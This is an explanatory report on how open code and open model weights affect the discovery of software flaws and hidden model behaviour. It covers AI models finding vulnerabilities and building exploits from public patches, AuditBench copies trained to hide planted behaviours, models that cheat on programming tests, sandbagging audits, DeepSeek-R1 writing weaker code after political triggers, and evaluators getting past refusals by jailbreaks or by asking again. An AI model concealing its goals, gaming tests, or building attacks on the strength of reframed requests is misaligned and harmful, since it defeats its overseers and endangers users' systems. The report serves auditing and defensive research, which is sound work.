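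Other kinds of testing are also useful when the code is available. In another of the thesis's studies, of nine versions of the same application, code review and attacks on the running program complemented each other. A third study looked at the rewards that Google and Mozilla pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their browsers. These programmes appeared to cost less than hiring full-time researchers for the same results, and Google's uncovered more flaws than Mozilla's for almost the same money.

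### Automated testing

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them to make new ones. In late 2016, after Heartbleed had shown how little testing some essential software received, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects for free. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped about 1,000 projects find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

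Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for signs that fuzzers had quickly cleared old flaws out of the Linux kernel, which has its own fuzzer, syzkaller. If they had, the average age of repaired vulnerabilities should first jump, as old flaws were fixed, and then fall, as newer ones were found soon after developers introduced them. The researchers compared memory errors, which fuzzers are good at finding, with other vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same trend, and neither showed the expected fall.

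Developers had fixed more than 3,000 kernel bugs that syzkaller found, but most never received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so the study did not count them. Its results therefore don't show that fuzzing failed. Some of the oldest flaws in the data also show why the expected fall might take a long time to appear. Two were memory errors in drivers for USB devices, each at least about 13 years old, and syzkaller found them after a researcher had reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017. Researchers with newer techniques later found more flaws in the same part of the kernel. Code described as already tested may therefore have been tested only with the methods available at the time.

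Fuzzers can also run a faulty line without triggering the fault. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

### AI systems and old flaws

Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems became much better at finding security flaws in code. The code they searched had been open all along, so this was close to a natural experiment on the effect of better searching.

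In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built to find vulnerabilities, discovered a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database. Existing fuzzing had missed it, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. By August 2025, Big Sleep had found 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software.

In January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve vulnerabilities at once. The security company AISLE had found all twelve with its AI system, and some had been in the code for more than 25 years. By then OpenSSL had been through years of continuous fuzzing and the audit that followed Heartbleed.

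Claude Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let a stranger crash a computer over the network. This flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it is not among their 140 vulnerabilities because nobody had found it. About a thousand searches of OpenBSD produced several dozen other findings, at a total cost that Anthropic put at under $20,000.

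The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code in February 2026. The scan produced 112 reports, and Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic notes that this was more than people had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

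In April, Mozilla fixed another 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. According to The Next Web, Mozilla had seen none that an elite human researcher could not have found. If so, the flaws had survived because experts had spent too few hours examining a program of Firefox's size. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the improvement to more capable models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. The results therefore depend on elicitation, as they do in tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

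In November, after this search, an OpenAI model found 81 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in code that developers added after April, but it would be a mistake to assume that the earlier searches found every flaw.

False reports were a serious problem at first. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received in 2025 were real, and many were AI-written nonsense. Mozilla also says the AI reports it received went from mostly worthless to useful. The 112 reports from February can't be used to calculate a false-report rate, because a report that does not describe a vulnerability may still describe an ordinary bug. Curl's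 experience probably differed from Mozilla's in large part because strangers hoping for a reward could send curl unchecked chatbot output, while Anthropic worked with Mozilla to decide which findings were worth reporting.

AI systems can search closed software too. In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn security fixes into working attacks (exploits). It succeeded with 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though it did not have the Windows source code. The two tasks differed too much to compare directly, but the Windows result suggests that keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to.

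### Learning from published repairs

A repair to open-source code can show attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends the new version to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. The time between publishing a fix and sending it to users is called the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report a test of this by Epoch AI, a research organisation, using the open-weight model GLM 5.3. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it then worked without further help.

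GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack let a web page read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page. Computing cost about $1,000 per release. Each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report.

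The published fixes were only part of the explanation. According to the same report, every attack also used an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome, which is also built mostly from open code, failed after about $100,000 of spending, so publishing source code does not by itself make a browser this easy to attack.

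The attacks took place in an experiment, and Epoch AI does not report that criminals did the same. But attackers move quickly once a flaw is public. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in Marimo, an open-source programming tool, in less than ten hours.

### Whether repairs can keep up

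Anderson's assumption that somebody fixes each flaw as soon as a tester finds it becomes less realistic as discovery speeds up. By late May 2026, about 50 organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* uses these figures to argue that finding flaws is no longer the difficult part.

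Mozilla has shown that a well-staffed project can fix security flaws much faster. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* says that Mozilla completed about 14 months' worth of security fixes in 30 days. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", but warned that teams may have to put everything else aside to do it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

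Few open-source projects could do that. Mozilla has paid security staff and had direct help from Anthropic, while XZ Utils depended on one volunteer. If the number of repairs depends on the number of people making them, as Neuhaus and Plattner's data suggest, a small project that receives fifty valid reports in a week may fall behind. *Who Writes the Bugs?*, an analysis of the Linux kernel by the investment firm Pebblebed, suggests that bugs would also be fixed sooner if developers kept maintaining the code they wrote.

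AI can also help repair flaws. Mozilla received suggested fixes from OpenAI's model along with the 81 vulnerabilities. Someone who understands the code still has to check such fixes, as Debian's change to OpenSSL showed.

Defenders may have only a short time to work through the reports. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Project Glasswing as a head start that ended when comparable abilities became openly available, though they acknowledge that defenders can use the open-weight model too (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic). Volunteers without access to Anthropic's restricted model can now run a similar search, but so can anyone who wants to attack their software.

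## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour with the weights in hand

To measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour, researchers train a behaviour into a model and give the model to an auditor who does not know what the behaviour is. They can then score the auditor, much as the Berkeley code review experiment scored thirty developers against seven known flaws. Other researchers have searched models that companies had already released, where nobody knows in advance what there is to find.

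### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) reports the main experiment with planted behaviours. It describes 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

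The team made four copies for each behaviour, one for each combination of two methods of planting it and two of hiding it. To plant a behaviour, they fine-tuned a copy either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about it. The documents described tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the copies trained on them learned to act as PRISM-4.

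Many copies then described their behaviour when asked. The team collected prompts that produced such admissions and trained the copies to give unrevealing answers instead. For half the copies, the training also penalised revealing answers, and this concealed the behaviour better.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then named ten behaviours that the audited model might have. Another AI model judged whether any of the ten was right. The team audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

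This scoring is generous, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses did not lower its score. A real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation can do harm. But the experiment does measure the quality of auditing, which *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes as "often presumed rather than tested".

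### The investigator's tools

In every audit, the agent could chat with the model and set its general instructions, which most paid services for developers allow. In 12 of the 13 configurations, the agent also had one extra tool.

Some of these tools change the form of the text the model receives. A chat model normally reads a conversation with markers that show who is speaking, then writes the assistant's next turn. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Secret goal description:", and the model has to continue from there. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. With text completion, it continues plain text that has no markers. A model that has learned to conceal something when it writes as an assistant may still reveal it in these unusual situations.

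The team also built "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent. Another tool gave the agent 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tried 106 standard scenarios on the model.

The remaining five tools use the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text:

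- Honesty steering adds a pattern of numbers to the activations that should push the model towards honest answers.
- Prefill steering does the same with a pattern taken from prefills that had drawn out admissions.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.
- The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.
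- An activation oracle is a second language model that describes the activations in ordinary sentences.

| What the agent had | Needs the model's internals? | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without a helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
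| Petri conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

Open weights make the three best tools easier to use, even though none of them involves looking inside the model, because all three require control over the exact text the model receives. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, while the provider of a closed model may not offer it. Outsiders who study a closed model are often closer to the situation in the 35.5% row.

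The tools that use activations had mixed results. On copies trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On copies with the stronger concealment training, they averaged three to four percentage points below chat. Over all 56 models, their success rate was about the same as chat's. Activation oracles and prefill steering did best, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little with any kind of model.

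These results probably understate what a person could do with the same methods. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle each gave the agent a fixed report on 50 general prompts the team had chosen beforehand. The agent could not apply these methods to the conversation it was having, which a researcher with the weights could easily do.

For some behaviours, the choice of tool made a large difference. The agent found one copy's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat. It found it in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

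The copies that praised only Anthropic's researchers were harder to catch, because the agent had to claim to work at Anthropic to see the praise. None of the tools that use activations helped. But when the agent used scaffolded user sampling, the models generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one copy and 14 of 16 of another.

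### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they give three reasons for it.

Agents under-used the tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed several behaviours in the document-trained copies, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of audits. Agents with prefilling often made the model start with words it would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

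The tools also produced false leads. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri. The Petri agents identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents with ordinary chat, but they identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, compared with 60.

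Finally, agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. Some copies cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries directly described another model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but agents misread this as flattery.

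Releasing a model's weights makes all these tools available to anyone with suitable computers, but people still have to choose a tool, use it well, separate clues from noise and think of the right explanation. Much of the difference between having access to a model and understanding it came from this kind of work. In AuditBench, for example, a helper that wrote better prompts raised the success rate of text completion from about 35% to 58% without giving the agent any further access to the model.

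Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the models by checking which settings produced evidence of the hidden behaviour, which they already knew. An auditor of Heron, the imaginary open-weight model, would not know its hidden behaviour in advance, but could practise on models like these first.

The team also discovered a behaviour they had planted by accident. Many of the copies with the stronger concealment training sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. This happened because about 11% of the training examples, on average, mistakenly gave the model a user's message to imitate. The team had the weights, the data and the code, but they noticed the problem only when an AI system checked 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found it in a fifth of them. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In a test of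 the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

### How far the results apply to real models

An agent's chance of success depended heavily on how the team trained the model. Across all the tools, agents found 51.3% of the behaviours in copies that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% in copies that learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than ordinary chat on these harder copies, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of copy is most like a released model with a real hidden behaviour.

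Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject changes a small and fairly recognisable part of its activations, while a behaviour that develops throughout training may leave more scattered traces. The main results also come from copies of a single model.

A stronger investigator would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the benefit of scaffolding to shrink as agents improve, because a capable agent could write its own varied prompts. Audits of AI models may improve as quickly as AI searches for flaws in source code have. AuditBench tested only one investigator, so it does not show how much audits have improved so far.

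Human auditors have also had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI in which expert auditors with access to models' internals could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

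### Measuring how quickly a model learns a behaviour

An auditor with the weights can also train the model and watch how it responds. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) uses this to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The method fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but lets the training change only a small random fraction of the adjustable weights, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training to show it everywhere.

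Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the researchers compare each result with unrestricted training:

*R* = (score after training a fraction *p* of the weights) ÷ (score after training all of them).

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. If *R* is close to 1, restricted training brought out nearly as much of the behaviour as full training. No model learns anything if the fraction is too small, and every model learns the behaviour easily if it is too large.

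Kane and colleagues first trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers, along with five well-behaved models for comparison. Restricted fine-tuning distinguished the two groups for all five behaviours, while ten prompting attacks, including forms of prefilling, did not. Restricted fine-tuning also distinguished the unaltered Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, from seven models in the smaller AuditBench set, which is based on it.

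They then tested released models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. Other researchers had discovered this with a large automated search for prompts. The same kind of search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Before fine-tuning, the model showed no sign of the false claims on the prompts that Kane and colleagues used. After they trained 5% of the adjustable weights, *R* was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

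The auditor still has to suspect roughly the right thing. The training examples do not need to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For example, to test the AuditBench model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and urged it to release models quickly. But the method cannot find behaviour on a subject that nobody has thought to test, and a positive result does not show when the behaviour appears. The seven AuditBench models were among those that showed their behaviours most clearly, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

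Outside auditors could use this method on a closed model only if the provider offered a fine-tuning service that let them restrict which weights change.

### Comparing two models from the inside

Programmers use a "diff" tool to list the lines that differ between two versions of a program, so they can review the changes without rereading everything. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a similar method for comparing AI models with different designs, intended to look for behaviour that no auditor had thought to test for.

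They fed the same text to two models and recorded the activations from a middle layer of each, matching them up at 100 million points in the text. They then trained a program called a crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations from a common dictionary of 131,072 features. For each piece of text, the program could use only about 200 features. Its main goal was to minimise the total error

‖*A* − *Â*‖² + ‖*B* − *B̂*‖²,

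where *A* and *B* are the real activations of the two models and *Â* and *B̂* are the rebuilt versions.

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss features unique to one model, because features that help rebuild both models' activations reduce the error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and let both use the remaining 90%. Anthropic's summary, *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026), compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation.

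An AI model then wrote a short description of each feature, based on the passages that activated it most strongly. Several features in the reserved sections matched real differences in behaviour:

- In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one feature controls how closely the model follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Others concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries.
- In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one feature controls claims that the United States is superior to other countries.
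- In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one feature controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and another makes the model say that it is ChatGPT.
- In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one feature controls Communist Party positions in much the same way as in Qwen.

The DeepSeek result is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because DeepSeek made that model by further training Qwen3-8B, and the feature may have come from Qwen.

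To test whether a feature affects behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the model answered. Qwen normally declines to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 in China. Weakening the party feature made it describe the protests and the army's use of force, while strengthening the feature made it defend the government's actions. An AI judge rated answers to 30 prompts at different feature strengths. The ratings showed a strong effect in Qwen but almost none when the researchers transferred the feature to Llama.

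Weakening the copyright feature in gpt-oss-20b led the model to attempt the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it soon began making them up. Strengthening the feature led the model to refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the comparison of Qwen and Llama to see whether the same features would appear. Of the five runs, three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and started from different random settings. The other two reserved 3% and 1%.

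| Feature | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Communist Party positions (Qwen) | 5 of 5 |
| American superiority (Llama) | 4 of 5 |
| China's foreign lending (Qwen) | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | 2 of 5 |

An auditor who ran the method once would probably find the broadest differences but could easily miss narrower ones. These figures cover only the comparison of Qwen and Llama, so they do not measure how reliably the method would find the copyright feature again.

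The researchers also had too many features to check by hand. In the main comparison, each model's reserved section held 6,553 features. After the researchers removed those that were inactive or that the AI model could not describe well, 5,129 remained for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to pick out any that might matter for safety or politics, and it flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most concerned subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, which both models handle in similar ways, so many were probably false alarms. The researchers presented five features from this comparison as clear findings.

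The computing was fairly cheap. Collecting the activations took three high-end graphics processors about a day, and training each crosscoder took one processor another day. Describing and testing the features required about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each comparison, which probably cost much more.

Only the copyright feature surprised Jiralerspong and Bricken, since earlier research had led them to expect the political ones. The method has therefore found one unexpected feature, the kind they built it to find, in a model with 20 billion weights. It looks only for differences between two models, so it would tend to miss a dangerous behaviour that both share. In early trials it had trouble comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of it, which is the comparison an auditor would need for most derivative models.

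### DeepSeek-R1's code after politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike, an American security company, used only prompts to find a stranger behaviour in a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in its instructions that had nothing to do with the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 variations and ran every prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers. An AI judge rated the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers.

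Without any such phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives the equivalent figure for a Western open model as 16%. When the instructions described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

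The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike could read the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In some cases the model planned the whole program in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. Because the researchers ran the weights themselves, they knew that no outside filter had caused the refusals. Someone using DeepSeek's own app could not have ruled out a filter.

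The evidence for insecure code is weaker than the evidence for refusals. Each variation produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure amounts to 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 normally. Among 121 variations, a few would score well above average by chance. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

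The effect on code remains unconfirmed. On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz described trying to reproduce it with a colleague on MATS, a research training programme. They tested two of the prominent phrases and a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. Asking the AI judge simpler yes-or-no questions about particular flaws gave the same result. As gersonkroiz acknowledged, CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method, and neither researcher had a background in security. With 100 answers for each phrase, they would probably have missed a rise from 19% to 27% even if it was real.

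The evidence for a political slant in DeepSeek-R1's answers is stronger. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the other models, most of which were Western, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not show this difference. On sensitive questions about American politics, neither version stood out. An auditor who tested only Amazon's copy would have reached the wrong conclusion about the version that DeepSeek published.

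DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the first reports of the coding problem appeared about eight months later. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded it on 17 September. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* cited *Washington Post* figures showing flaws in about 23% of ordinary answers and more than 42% of answers when the project was for the Islamic State. CrowdStrike published its method and the lower figures on 20 November. Anyone able to run the model could have done the same tests in the first week after its release, but they would have needed a reason to include subjects such as Tibet in their coding requests.

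CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the Communist Party's positions taught the model to associate certain names with bad qualities, and that this also affected its programming, but says it does not have enough information to know. The weights alone have not settled the question. The training data might settle it, but DeepSeek has not released that data.

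## What evaluators learned about released open models

On 16 June 2026, Z.ai published the roughly 750 billion weights of its language model GLM-5.2. Unlike the AuditBench models, it had no deliberately planted behaviour, so testers had no known answer to check their findings against. Z.ai had reported scores for programming, science and mathematics, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company reported none for hacking ability, for safeguards, or for how well the model resists manipulation when it works as an agent.

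The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that tests AI models. It and at least three other organisations ran their own tests of GLM-5.2, so the model is a good example of what skilled teams can learn from the same weights.

### Four tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) is by Irregular, an AI security research company. The nonprofit SaferAI tested both hacking and biology, and The Next Web reports its main results in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

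| | CAISI | AISI | Irregular | SaferAI, as reported by The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it ran the model | Downloaded the weights and ran a compressed copy on its own cloud servers | Not through Z.ai's own service | Ran the weights itself | Not stated |
| Hacking tasks | 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine; 285 hacking puzzles | 70 short tasks; simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack | Short technical tasks; multi-stage attacks; open-ended research on real targets | An offensive hacking benchmark |
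| Budget | 300 messages per browser flaw; 1 million weighted tokens per puzzle | 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a short task; 100 million per network attack | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards in place | The model's trained refusals, with no added filter | The model's trained refusals, which hardly interfered | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on long ones | Strong on short tasks; completed no multi-stage attack | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7; no refusals |
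| Stated limits | Did not test copies without refusals | Little tuning to draw out the model's best; no live defenders in the networks | None stated | None stated |

SaferAI may have run the weights itself or sent its tasks to Z.ai's service. Either way, its finding about refusals probably holds for the weights, because a provider can add refusals with a filter but has little reason to remove any.

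CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. On its published scale, a 400-point lead over another model means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed 91% of the time.

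The method is useful because it places models on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests. But it gives each model a single number for hacking, and so assumes that a model that is better at one hacking task is better at all of them. The other teams' results suggest this is not quite true of GLM-5.2.

### Why it refused some requests and not others

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each task could run to 300 messages, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

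These results are consistent if the model's refusals depend mainly on how a request describes its purpose. Security professionals build attacks to test defences, so a request to build one is not malicious in itself, and a criminal can make the same request without giving the reason. The second test is therefore a better measure of how far the refusals would hinder a competent attacker. An evaluator who had run only the first would have judged the model too favourably.

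AISI's testers also met little resistance from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. It occasionally refused a short task, but they got past this by asking again a few times.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. SaferAI saw no refusals on its biology tasks, while CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions, more than other Chinese models did but far fewer than American models did. SaferAI's tasks were "dual-use", meaning the knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. The difference in refusals may come from the different questions, and running the same questions on both setups would test this.

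Refusals caused more trouble with Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, where they were so consistent that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. CAISI avoided this problem when measuring the abilities of closed American models because it could use versions with the outer filters switched off. Evaluators without such access can measure hacking ability more fully in an open model than in a well-guarded closed one.

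Some of the findings were favourable. CAISI tested whether an attacker could take over GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that the model read while working for a user. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated search for new attacks needed more tries against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than against closed American models.

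### Short tasks and long attacks

Each of AISI's short tasks tests a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. The tasks range from ones a data analyst could solve to ones for specialists with more than ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, has about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI ran each model on the network ten times. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

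A small difference in reliability per step can make a large difference to a model's chance of completing a long attack. If a model completes each step with an independent probability *r*, its chance of completing all 32 steps is *r*³². This is 72% when *r* is 0.99 but only 19% when it is 0.95, even though the two models would be hard to tell apart on single steps. Real steps are not equally difficult, and a model can retry many of them, so GLM-5.2 may instead have reached one step that it could not do. AISI says its data cannot separate the two explanations.

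Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.2 was limited by its reliability. The model wrote custom attacks and changed its approach when the first one failed, and Irregular found its technical depth on short tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those three did better on the multi-stage attacks, none of which GLM-5.2 solved. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on that progress in the later stages.

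The two scoring systems also make the difference look bigger than it is. AISI gives credit for each step, while Irregular counts only fully solved scenarios. Each of CAISI's tests involves a single program or puzzle, not a whole network, so it makes sense that its rating agrees with AISI's rating for short tasks.

A model that cannot finish an attack alone may still greatly help a person who takes over when it stalls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests, searches by experts and uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Each method assumes a different kind of attacker. CAISI, AISI and Irregular reported no uplift trials of GLM-5.2, so their results are weak evidence about how much the model would help a beginner.

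### Early headlines

Outsiders published the first security results within nine days. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the companies Semgrep and Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models. The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* said the model matched Claude Mythos Preview at finding bugs, but the article advised scepticism about exact percentages.

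CAISI's tests showed a much larger gap. CAISI scored models on a 16-level scale by how powerful an attack they could build from each browser flaw.

| Model | Share of possible successes on the browser flaws | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

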